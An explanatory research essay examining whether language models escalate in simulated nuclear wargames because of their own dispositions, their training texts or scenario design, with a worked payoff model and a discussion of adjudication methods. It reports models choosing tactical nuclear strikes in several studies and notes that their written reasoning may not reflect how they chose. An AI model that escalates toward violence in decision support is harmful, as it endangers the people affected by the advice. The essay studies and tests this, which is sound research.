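# Do language models escalate in simulated crises because of their values or because of the scenario?

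## The dispute and the parts of a simulated crisis

In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict and see what follows. Armed forces and universities use wargames to study events that have rarely or never happened, especially nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as players. The models often escalate, meaning they make moves that raise the intensity or scope of the conflict, from sanctions to nuclear attack.

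Researchers disagree about why language models escalate in simulated crises. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he reported that 95% of the crises involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in the theatre of war rather than strategic attacks on cities or the enemy's homeland forces. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported that models found ways out of a border dispute between nuclear powers until the analysts gave one side an explicit goal.

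The answer also matters outside simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. If the escalation comes from the models, it will also occur in that work. If the games cause it, it will occur wherever someone writes a request that resembles one of them, and a different request may avoid it.

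### How a model plays a crisis

The player in a simulated crisis is a language model, a program that receives and returns text. The designers first write a scenario, which is everything they tell the model: the situation, its role, the stakes, the rules and the available moves. The model replies with a move. Some designers supply a menu, usually an escalation ladder, which is a list of possible moves ordered by severity. The idea goes back to the American strategist Herman Kahn. Other designers let the model write its own orders. A fixed rule, a human judge or another model then decides what happens as a result of the players' moves, a step called adjudication. The designers' software adds the result to the record and includes the record in the next prompt. This cycle repeats until a turn limit or a victory rule ends the game.

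*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which eight copies of one model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote brief private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The actions changed each nation's military capacity, GDP and other figures according to fixed constants, and a second language model summarized the consequences for the next day's prompts. In Payne's simulation, two models choose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options. Each model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced.

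In both designs, the model's only record of earlier turns is what the software includes in its prompt. A consequence that nobody writes down can enter the game only if the model supplies it from what it learned in training.

### Where a consequence can go missing

In an invented case, two nuclear-armed countries, Arden and Brell, dispute a border valley, and a model plays Arden's president. Brell's tanks have taken most of the valley, and on turn 9 the model orders a short-range nuclear strike on the tank column. In a real war, that strike would kill soldiers and villagers, spread fallout over Arden's own farms, risk a retaliatory strike, and deprive Arden of allies and trade for years. Any of these becomes an omitted consequence if the designers don't state it, score it or play it out, which can happen in four places in a design.

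One part is the objective the scenario gives the player. Suppose Arden's briefing is only to recover the valley. The strike serves that order, and the villagers have no bearing on whether the president succeeds. They would matter if the order were to keep the country safe and to recover the valley if possible. Payne's scenario texts tend to set narrow objectives. In one of them allies are watching, and weakness will set off "a cascade of defections" to the rival. In another the side that holds more territory after 15 turns wins an entire mining concession and the other side gets nothing. These texts describe the consequences of yielding at length and contain little about the consequences of launching a nuclear strike, though one includes a warning that a miscalculation could be catastrophic. Payne (2026) adds in *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the same study, that the models were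 reminded of the "devastating implications" of all-out nuclear war.

A scenario's payoffs can omit something that its objective includes. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to the player under the terms that the scenario states or scores. For example, Arden's designers could tell the president to protect the population and still score the game in square kilometres. Payne's simulation keeps a running balance of territory. Each turn, the side with the more severe move gains ground, broadly in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points ends the game in a knockout. Combat wears down both sides' forces, so a nuclear exchange weakens both, but civilian deaths don't affect the territorial balance.

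Another part of a simulated crisis is the aftermath, meaning everything that follows a move beyond its immediate military effect. After Arden's strike, for example, the adjudicator might report that the tanks are gone and Arden holds the valley again, and turn 10 might begin with no mention in the prompt of the burn wards or the panic in Arden's capital. Describing the aftermath is separate from scoring it, since a game can describe deaths in detail without counting them in the score, or deduct points for them without mentioning them. Concern about such omissions predates language models. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, who found nuclear use more likely in heavily automated wargames and suspected that the computer models underrepresented the non-material costs of war.

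The last part is the horizon, which is how long the player believes the game will last. Suppose Arden's president knows that turn 9 is the final one. Brell will have no turn 10 in which to retaliate, so even a careful adjudicator cannot report a retaliation. Twelve of Payne's 21 games had a deadline, meaning a known last turn. If a game was still running at that point, whoever held more territory won.

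The model still knows what nuclear weapons do, because its training texts include histories of Hiroshima and plenty of fiction about fallout. A model playing Arden's president can bring up the villagers unasked. Whether it does, and whether it gives them weight even though they don't affect the score, depends on the model. But if a briefing mentions only territory, a player may also infer that only territory counts in this exercise, as people do when they play a board game. So the omission alone does not show whether the game or the player produced the strike.

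### Three explanations

Payne attributes much of the behavior to the models themselves, mainly because identical state profiles and scenarios produced very different play. In the scenario with the watching allies, a game between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each model also played both states during the tournament and kept its style when it changed sides.

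Payne suspects that part of the difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like diplomatic language, so a model may learn to prefer avoiding escalation, even where escalation would win. GPT-5.2 showed such restraint in open-ended games but gave up much of it when a deadline made defeat certain, so Payne calls it a conditional pacifist. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the link, and that differences in the underlying model could also explain the pattern.

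Differences between models on the same prompt cannot come from the prompt alone, so this is good evidence that something in the models matters. The evidence is weaker on what the three models had in common, which is that none of them ever took any of the eight conciliatory moves on the ladder. Payne suggests that training may leave models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But several of his scenarios state outright that backing down will be ruinous, so a model that treats concessions this way may only be accepting what it was told.

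In April 2026 Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, examined the texts from which the models learn. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy leans heavily toward "coercive strategies, deterrence theory, and the instrumental logic of nuclear signaling". Its classics, by Kahn, Thomas Schelling and others, analyse threat, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames on the subject mostly start when somebody is already considering nuclear use. Few authors have written about how to stop a war after a limited nuclear strike, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Official statements add to the imbalance, because a state that wants to deter others has to sound willing to use nuclear weapons.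 Public doctrine therefore overstates that willingness, while the doubts that officials voice in private probably never reach the training data.

Panda and Reddie call it only plausible that models get their tendency to escalate from the writing they were trained on. Two years earlier, Rivera and colleagues had briefly suggested a possible reason: scholars of international relations mostly study how nations escalate. They said this needed testing. The idea is mainly a proposal about where a tendency came from, rather than a rival to Payne's hypothesis about human feedback. Panda and Reddie misdescribe that hypothesis as one about models prone to escalate; in Payne's paper, training with human feedback explains why models hold back. The training-text idea best explains behavior the models share, since their developers presumably use much the same public writing. It explains the differences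 between models less well. In the 2024 simulations, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least, although both came from the same company.

That September, League and Dawson suggested that the structure of the game, and in particular its goals, explains the escalation. In their calm runs the players set their own agendas, while the nuclear strikes came in runs with an assigned objective. This is evidence against Panda and Reddie's explanation, because a tendency toward coercion absorbed from the training texts should have shown in the calm runs too. The evidence is weak so far, since League and Dawson had only a few runs of each case and write that these cannot separate the explanations. Their players also differed from Payne's in two ways, writing free-form moves as well as choosing their own goals, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. More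 runs of the same kind would not help much, because every game with the same model repeats that model's bias. But if League and Dawson are right, the earlier studies are "measures of the harness, not the models", where the harness is the rules and software around the player.

### Telling them apart

The three accounts can all be true. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, reduced the crisis to a game in which two models choose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. He told the players only how the outcomes ranked, from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. When the players did not know how long the game would run, 65% of games ended in war, though the rate differed widely among the four models he tested. When he told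 them it would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, whichever model was playing.

A disposition here means a tendency of the model that persists when the scenario's wording, payoffs and horizon vary. Jensen and colleagues use a related standard. They attribute a pattern to the model itself only if it persists through changes that should make no difference, such as repeating the question or shuffling the options. Varying the payoffs is a stricter test, because a sensible player should respond to them. A model can change its moves in response and still have a disposition if, for example, it chooses force more often than another model in every version of the game, even if both choose force less when its payoff is lower.

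A model's disposition to escalate shows up as a rate over many runs, so one dramatic game is poor evidence of it. When Jensen and colleagues put identical crisis questions to eight models, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. But five runs of one model on the same question all agreed only 43% of the time. Wording can also change the rate. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) keeps the history and payoffs fixed and changes only the language, and some models recommend a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. For those models, the English rate doesn't qualify as a disposition. Leaving the harms of escalation out of the scenario can't explain the difference either, because the payoffs are the same in both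 languages.

If the scenario causes the escalation, by contrast, escalation should shrink or vanish when the designers change the scenario and keep the same model. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one element of the set-up and holds the rest fixed. Elbaum and Panter did something close to this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), where two simple interventions in an existing wargame substantially reduced escalation, which supports the scenario explanation.

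The theory that escalation comes from training texts is the hardest to test, because testing it requires changing the training. A clean experiment would train two copies of a model, adding a large amount of writing on restraint and war termination to the training data of one, and put both through the same crisis. A clue that is easier to get would come from presenting identical payoffs as a dispute between shipping firms. If the model escalated less without the vocabulary of deterrence, the strategic literature would be a likely source of the escalation.

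League and Dawson want to start with their own question because it needs the fewest resources: a few hundred runs of one scenario with a single version of one model, so that updates don't affect the results. They would vary whether the model picks its moves from a menu or writes its own, and whether its goal is assigned or self-chosen. Escalation that appeared only with an assigned goal would favour their account. Escalation in all four combinations would point toward the model, but would not show whether it came from the texts or from later training. It would also not rule out the game as a cause, because the proposal does not vary the score, the aftermath or the horizon.

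## How wargames decide what follows a move

Professional wargamers have several methods of adjudication, or deciding what follows a move, and the choice affects which consequences the players hear about. Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer, von Reisswitz, and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops in a game. Early players resolved each move with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study of how referees rule on moves.

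Armed forces still use both methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says adjudication needs more careful thought than any other design choice, and its definitions match those in the US Naval War College's handbook almost word for word. It criticises NATO's definition of a war game, a simulation of a military operation using specific rules, data, methods and procedures, for leaving out the players' decisions. The definition it adopts instead says that events in the game both affect those decisions and depend on them, which is possible only if players hear about the consequences.

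### One strike under four kinds of adjudication

Suppose human players and a team of umpires take over the dispute between Arden and Brell, and Arden's president again orders a short-range nuclear strike on Brell's tanks.

Under rigid adjudication, the umpire applies rules and data that the designers settled before the game. The umpire looks up the effect of a small warhead on armour in open ground, rolls a die if the table requires it, and announces that Brell has lost forty of its sixty tanks. A thorough designer might have added a fallout table, which closes part of the valley to Arden's own infantry. But Arden's president learns nothing about how allies or voters react unless somebody wrote a table for that too. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), a report on a meeting at the Naval War College, describes physical attacks as relatively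 easy to adjudicate and effects on public opinion as difficult, largely because wargamers lack rules and tables for information operations.

The table for the tanks would not be very reliable either, because nobody has fought a war with tactical nuclear weapons. Downes-Martin argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that the common methods break down on novel problems with little experience or data. One of his two examples is a regional nuclear conflict.

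In free adjudication, the umpire decides what follows a move from professional judgement and experience, so the players can face any consequence the umpire chooses. A former artillery officer might report the destroyed tanks and the blocked road. A former ambassador might open the next turn with Arden's largest trading partner closing its ports. Each could defend the ruling, but Arden's president would face a different situation on turn 10. Downes-Martin therefore objects to treating adjudicators as impartial controllers. He calls them dominant players, and in Epstein's account of his argument, whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Downes-Martin wants analysts to study the umpires' behaviour as they study the players'.

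In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the table's result and can change or overrule it. Arden's president hears about the forty tanks and anything the umpire chooses to add. Umpires who work this way often moderate results, pulling them toward the average to keep a training exercise on course or to soften extremes in an analytical one. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that moderation can hide how vulnerable a plan is to chance and bad luck. With a nuclear strike, the unlucky outcome is the main concern. Perhaps nine such strikes in ten would produce a frightened pause and the tenth a general nuclear war. If the umpire always reported the typical result, Arden's strikes would never lead to general war in the game.

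In a matrix game, the players argue about what a move achieves. Arden's president gives several reasons why the strike will stop the tanks without provoking retaliation, the other players may give reasons why it won't, and a ruling follows a short discussion. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, a US Defense Department publication, notes that methods also differ in how much they leave to chance. Some umpires announce a result, while others set odds based on the strength of the arguments and roll dice.

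A matrix game can include political consequences that no table covers, but only if a participant has a reason to raise them. Brell's player will surely mention retaliation, and a player representing Arden's main ally will mention the treaty. If nobody represents the farmers in the valley, the strike may go ahead without anyone mentioning them. The result also depends on how the group combines its opinions. Epstein describes a version by the British wargame designer Tom Mouat in which all participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates simultaneously. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, which keeps one unreasonable estimate from skewing the result but would also discount the estimate of a lone participant who correctly expected a general war. Mouat therefore also records the spread of the estimates.

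The UK Ministry of Defence suggests rigid, computerised methods for clear problems such as combat, and free or consensual methods for "soft" ones. A tactical nuclear strike poses both kinds of problem, since its effects include a physical blast and the political reaction of allies. Payne's simulation and Rivera and colleagues' are both largely rigid because they use fixed formulas for most of the adjudication.

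In *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) classify games separately by how freely players may invent moves and how freely the adjudicator may invent outcomes. Payne's crises, with their menu of moves and territorial formula, allow little of either freedom, much like chess and the original Prussian game. In such games, a political consequence that the designers forgot cannot affect the outcome.

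### Pressures that come from the game

Adjudication can also affect whether a strike happens at all. Players in a turn-based game are asked for a move each turn, which favours acting over waiting. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University who studied the archives of American Cold War games, described an extreme case at the forum that Burns and colleagues report on. In one of the few games in which players used nuclear weapons, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency. The umpires carried it out much later without asking the team again.

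The players explained afterwards that they had used the weapons "because they could not think of anything else", and that they might not have done so with more time for discussion. One participant in the forum suspected the game's mechanics: "Much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order." So the record of that game includes a nuclear strike for which the players never gave the final order. Payne's tournament doesn't have this particular flaw, because the models choose their actions one turn at a time.

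Human players may also feel pressure not to escalate that comes from outside the rules. Pauly found senior officials reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when the umpires asked them directly. Several people at the forum agreed, and one remarked that the players apparently did not want their peers to see them as warmongers after the game. Someone who plays the president of Arden and destroys the valley has to face the other players afterward, even if the designers wrote no aftermath. A language model does not, so a scenario without an aftermath leaves out more for a model than for a person.

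A different problem arises when players know which turn is last. The UK Ministry of Defence lists as a merit of matrix games that their series of actions and counter-actions forces participants to live with their decisions over time. Players who strike on the final turn avoid this. They can do so even when the scenario has no deadline, because human players usually know when the day's session ends. If the exercise ends at four o'clock and Arden launches at ten to four, the umpires have little time to describe what happened to the valley.

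It is hard to tell from professional wargames how much knowing in advance when a game will end changes the way trained officers play. A proper test would compare many runs of one crisis, some with an announced ending and some without. League and Dawson observe that wargames normally have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the adjudication team. A difference in outcome between two runs might therefore come from the schedule or from a change of umpire.

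Other games stop when nuclear weapons are used. *Proud Prophet*, an American wargame of 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange and a ruined world. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) quotes its final message: "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Nobody had to govern what remained, but people can evidently react to an aftermath that they only imagine. The game shocked its participants, and Rautenbach credits it with helping to shift US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

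A language model may imagine the ruin that follows a war, but it receives no more prompts once the game ends, so it makes no further decisions that the ruin could affect. Chupilkin's two-player game is a clear example because any attack ends play, so neither player ever has to act after a war.

### Making players face the aftermath

Designers can conceal which turn is last by preparing more turns than they intend to play, or by letting chance decide after each turn whether the game continues. Arden's president then has to allow for a turn 10 when choosing a move on turn 9. Designers must also disguise the timetable from human players, but with language models they only need to keep the turn limit out of the prompt.

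Concealing when the game ends gives Brell a chance to retaliate, but it doesn't show the players what happened to the villagers. Exercise staff can do that with injects, which are pieces of news they give players during the game. In NATO exercises, staff plan these in advance. They list the main events and the incidents that make up each one, and the incidents reach the players as injects. After the strike, Arden's president might receive casualty figures from the valley's hospital and then a phone call from an angry ally.

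The political scientist John Emery, whose concern about automated wargames Rivera and colleagues cited, thinks detail of this kind affects moral judgement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, quotes him tracing empathy in wargames to "being made to feel the weight of decision-making". The study's designers drew on his argument when they included morally significant choices of target. But Emery's claim is a hypothesis about human players. A vivid hospital report might change a model's choice because the report supplies a consequence the model had neglected, or because it hints that the designers disapprove of the strike.

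Injects can also bias a game. The UK Ministry of Defence tells designers to avoid scripting the story in advance. If the staff sent news of burned children after every strike but no news after a retreat, they would be steering the players toward restraint, much as Payne's warnings about lost credibility steer them away from it. A fairer set of injects would cover both choices. If Arden gave up the valley, for example, its president might hear from families living under Brell's occupation.

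Some designers have players continue after nuclear use, so a first strike leads to new decisions instead of ending the game. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *A Strange Game*, which is set in a future where the taboo against nuclear weapons has already broken down. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) explains that players explore how to deter further strikes during a war, after the first ones have happened.

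RAND's "The Day After" exercises go further, because players face the aftermath and then return to the earlier decision. Arden's president would spend a session dealing with fallout on the farms and a hostile parliament, then return to turn 9, with Brell's tanks still in the valley. If the president now holds fire, the first decision probably depended on overlooking something. A second strike would be hard to explain by ignorance of the aftermath.

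The method would suit language models well. A human player can't forget the first session, so nobody can say what that person would have decided the second time without it. With a model, the designers can restore the record exactly as it stood on turn 9, then show the aftermath to one copy and withhold it from another, as in an ablation study.

The other common remedy is the debrief, in which players explain after the game what they did and why. Wargamers disagree about how much the decisions matter on their own. Pete Pellegrino told the Naval War College forum that if you focus on the adjudicated results instead of the players' decisions, you have "got your eye on the wrong ball". Downes-Martin thinks even the decisions are the wrong main output and, according to Epstein, wants designers to collect the reasoning behind them. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) likewise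 describes professional games as investigations of process, whose endings may be less informative than what comes before.

The Soviet team's strike supports Downes-Martin's view. A table of outcomes would list it with deliberate attacks, and only the players' explanation distinguishes it from them. Studies of language models mostly report rates of escalation, which are outcomes. Many also save the reasoning the model writes before each move, which helps, although that reasoning may not be what produced the move.

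### When the adjudicator is a language model

Free adjudication needs experienced people and a lot of their time, so language models are an attractive substitute. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that a few seminars there used models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. Small Wars Journal reports that AI cut adjudication time from hours to minutes in US Air Force exercises. A model can also rule on moves that no designer expected and describe consequences, such as burn wards and closed ports, without a prewritten table.

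Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology think this freedom is dangerous. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026), they argue that when models fill both roles, a model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation. Two of the five failures they identify concern the adjudicator: opacity, and escalation that arises through adjudication.

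In the Arden case, suppose the president orders only a warning shot into an empty part of the valley, and a model adjudicator rules that Brell's rocket forces have gone on alert. The designers could look up the reason if a rule had produced this result, or ask for it if a human umpire had. They can ask the model too, but its explanation may not describe how it reached the ruling. If the president then responds to the alert by striking the rocket bases, a researcher who counts the moves will record that the player escalated, even though the player may have responded sensibly to a danger that the adjudicator invented.

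An adjudicator could also encourage escalation by ruling too favorably for the player. If it ruled after every strike that Brell had asked for talks, a player that reads the record would have good reason to strike again. In either case, the rulings would be the cause, and replacing the player would not change them.

Matlin and Riedl conclude that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that outsiders can audit. They think ordinary benchmarks can't provide that evidence, and that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. Their position paper establishes a possible cause of escalation but doesn't measure how often that cause operates.

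Some developers answer such worries by comparing a model's rulings with those of people. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that a model adjudicator agreed closely with three human adjudicators on 500 decisions from 25 historical wargames, averaging 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement shows that a model can imitate human adjudicators, but if they tend to leave out civilian deaths or the reaction of allies, a model that imitates them faithfully will too.

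Epstein's study comes closest to testing the adjudicator directly. He took 378 scripted moves from nine games about a security incident at an AI company, with roles such as the laboratory, the investigators and the regulator. For each move, the player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein then kept the moves and dice rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator. In one of his examples, a player claims a 60% chance of success and rolls a 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the move succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the same move fails.

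Much of the variation in outcomes came from the model's freedom to set the target number. When Epstein ran the same model twice on the same moves, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed if the model started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% changed if it set the target itself. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share of changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points above the share from rerunning the same model, a difference too small for nine games to confirm. A researcher whose model adjudicator sets its own targets should therefore run it more than once before treating a ruling as part of the scenario.

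The totals can hide all this. A panel of four models overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but 24 of those changes turned failures into successes and 16 did the reverse, so the number of successes rose by only 8. Conclusions that rested on many rulings mostly stayed the same when the adjudicator changed. The choice of adjudicator mattered more for a conclusion that depended on a single move in each game. A new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

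Crisis games may be vulnerable in the same way, since their course can depend on one or two rulings, such as whether the enemy detected a launch. Epstein let the models on the panel answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, even in doubtful cases.

These results don't measure escalation or show which rulings were right. Scripts supplied the moves, so no player could react to a new ruling, and Matlin and Riedl's argument depends on that reaction. Epstein found no earlier study that compared these methods with everything else fixed, and he notes that Rivera and colleagues did not vary the adjudication either. No published experiment appears to have changed the adjudicator in a simulated military crisis and measured whether the players then escalated more.

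Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could put one player model through the same crisis many times, using a rulebook to decide outcomes in some runs and different model adjudicators in others. They would also need to vary what the adjudicator reports. If the player launched more second strikes when the adjudicator described only destroyed tanks than when it also described dead villagers, the omission of those deaths would account for part of the escalation.

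## What the payoffs predict when costs are left out

A player that cares only about the stated payoffs will sometimes launch nuclear weapons. Researchers can work out when by using a payoff model, a short calculation of what each choice is worth to the player. Only escalation beyond that baseline is evidence of a disposition to escalate.

On turn 9, Brell's tanks hold most of the valley, and Arden's president can strike or hold back. A strike recovers the valley with probability p and ends the game whether or not it works. Recovering the valley is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. The scenario may include a cost, c, for the aftermath of a strike. The president may also have a personal aversion to striking, d, that is not part of the scenario. Both apply even if the strike fails, so striking is worth p − c − d.

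If the president holds back, the game continues with probability s. V is what continuing is worth, for example 0.4 if Arden would recover the valley in 40% of the games that go on. If the game stops instead, Arden has lost. Holding back is therefore worth s times V, and the president strikes when

p − c − d > sV

### Two separate reasons to hold back

The table shows what a president with no personal aversion (d = 0) does when a strike has a 30% chance of working (p = 0.3).

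| Stated cost (c) | Chance of another turn (s) | Value of continuing (V) | Striking is worth | Holding back is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 0.3 | 0 | Strike |
| 0.5 | 0 | any | −0.2 | 0 | Hold back |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | Hold back |
| 0.2 | 0 | any | 0.1 | 0 | Strike |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Strike |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Hold back |

In the top row, turn 9 is the last and the aftermath has no cost. The strike will probably fail, but the president loses nothing by trying. A stated cost of 0.5 makes the strike a bad choice. The prospect of more turns also makes it a bad choice, even when the aftermath has no cost, because a 90% chance of a future worth 0.4 comes to 0.36, which is more than the strike's 0.3.

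Cost and horizon are therefore separate causes of restraint and need separate tests. Scoring the deaths in a game with a known last turn raises c and leaves s at zero, while concealing the last turn raises s and leaves c unchanged. Researchers should also test both changes together. In the bottom three rows, a cost of 0.2 doesn't prevent the strike, and neither does a 50% chance of another turn, but the combination does. Someone who tested only one change would see no difference and might conclude that it never matters.

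A deadline can also cause a strike well before the last turn. Suppose turn 10 is the last, and Arden expects Brell to strike then, which would cut Arden's chance of success to 0.2. On turn 9 the president is certain of another turn, but that turn is worth only 0.2, so striking now at 0.3 is better. If Brell foresees this, it has a reason to strike on turn 8, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, can continue back to turn 1.

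In Payne's deadline games, the side that is behind is in a situation close to the one in the top row. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of its games with a deadline.

### What a strike reveals about the player

One scenario can only put a bound on a language model's aversion. If the model strikes in the situation in the top row, its aversion must be below 0.3, but it could be 0 or 0.29. A president with an aversion of 0.29 would be considerably reluctant to use the weapon, and would give up a 29% chance of recovering the valley to avoid it.

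Varying the odds of success narrows the estimate of a model's aversion to striking. If a model strikes when the chance of success is 30% but holds back when it is 10%, its aversion lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a test at 20% would halve that range. Raising the stated cost to 0.2 while keeping the odds at 30% tests the same point as lowering the odds to 10%, provided the model takes the stated cost at face value. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so researchers would look for the odds at which a model strikes half the time.

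A disposition to escalate would appear as a negative d. If a model struck at 30% odds on the last turn despite a stated cost of 0.5, it would be accepting an expected loss of 0.2, which the stated payoffs could not explain. A strike in the top row is not evidence of this disposition, because an indifferent player would strike there too. Holding back there would be more informative, because it would mean that the model's aversion was at least 0.3 or that it had not understood the game.

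Economists call this approach revealed preference, meaning that they infer what people want from their choices instead of their statements. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites two recent studies that apply it to language models by checking whether the models' choices satisfy standard axioms of rationality. A model that strikes when the chance of success is 20% but holds back at 30%, with everything else the same, fails such a check, and no single value of d describes its choices.

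Consistent choices can still have several explanations. For example, three presidents might all strike in the top row. One has no aversion to nuclear weapons. Another has an aversion of 0.2, which the 30% chance of winning outweighs. The third has an aversion of 0.5 but distrusts the briefing and believes the chance of winning is 60%. A researcher who assumes that all three believe the briefing will wrongly conclude that the third president's aversion is below 0.3.

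Computer scientists have the same problem when they try to infer a reward function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, from an agent's behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Doubling every score doesn't change the agent's choices, and a function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because no move is then worse than another. More observations rule out some reward functions but always leave more than one.

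*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated games, notes that different strategies can produce identical play if they differ only in situations that never arise. For example, if Brell never launches a missile, nobody learns whether Arden's president would have retaliated. Similarly, a game that stops at the first attack doesn't show what the players would have done afterwards.

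In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) tried to infer models' values from their choices in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Eight models played six roles, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland. From 3,604 games, Adl and Williams estimated how much weight each model gave to material self-interest, reciprocity, equality, respect for norms and keeping commitments. But all eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its original level.

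The framing may have changed what the models thought was at stake or the weights themselves. Either way, weights that describe a model's choices under one wording may not predict its choices under another.

### How a player may read an omission

The main objection to the payoff model is that any cost the scenario omits counts as zero in the table, but a player can still take that cost into account.

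A language model may fill in the missing cost from general knowledge. In one of Jensen and colleagues' questions, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, and some advisers want a high-yield nuclear strike in response. The model in their example rejects the strike because it could lead to "an uncontrollable strategic nuclear exchange", a risk the model seems to have added itself, and chooses to threaten nuclear force instead.

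In the payoff model, a cost that the language model assumes has the same effect as a personal aversion, so choices in one scenario cannot distinguish the two, but changing the scenario can. Suppose the briefing says that Arden has evacuated the valley and the wind will carry the fallout out to sea. A president who held back because of the villagers and the farms now has less reason to hold back, while one who objects to nuclear weapons as such will still do so. Stating a cost could even increase escalation. If the language model had assumed a cost of 0.5 and the scenario then stated a cost of 0.1, a strike with a 30% chance of success would become worthwhile.

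A model may instead follow the conventions of games, in which deaths don't count unless the rules mention them. Telling the model that the valley is empty would then make no difference, because the villagers didn't count anyway. But adding one sentence about deaths might reduce strikes even without a score penalty, because the deaths would then be part of the game. Presenting the same payoffs as a real request for advice should also change the model's choice.

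Another possibility is that the model treats its objective as an order that overrides everything else. It may believe that the villagers matter but conclude that somebody with more authority has already taken them into account. Describing the deaths would then have little effect unless the objective included protecting the population. The horizon would still matter, because a president with orders to recover the valley should wait if waiting offers a better chance of recovering it.

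Three changes to the scenario could therefore distinguish these readings. If strikes increase when the scenario says the valley is empty, the model had been accounting for harm that the scenario left out. If that change has no effect, but describing deaths without scoring them reduces strikes, the model was probably following the conventions of games. If only a new objective has an effect, the model was obeying an order. Real results would be less clear, because more than one reading may apply to a model, and a sentence about deaths may also hint at what the designers want.

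If the scenario doesn't specify how long the game will last, the player also has to estimate s. Researchers can overlook this too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated game that always lasted 15 rounds, although the prompts never gave the length. The paper's first version judged the models' cooperation as if they had known when the game would end. The second version withdraws that assessment, because cooperation can be rational for a player that expects the game to continue.

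### Experiments that change the chance of another round

Much of the controlled evidence on the time horizon comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points within a round, so the reason to cooperate is that the opponent may respond in later rounds. Defection is much milder than a nuclear strike, since it only lowers the other player's score and doesn't end the match.

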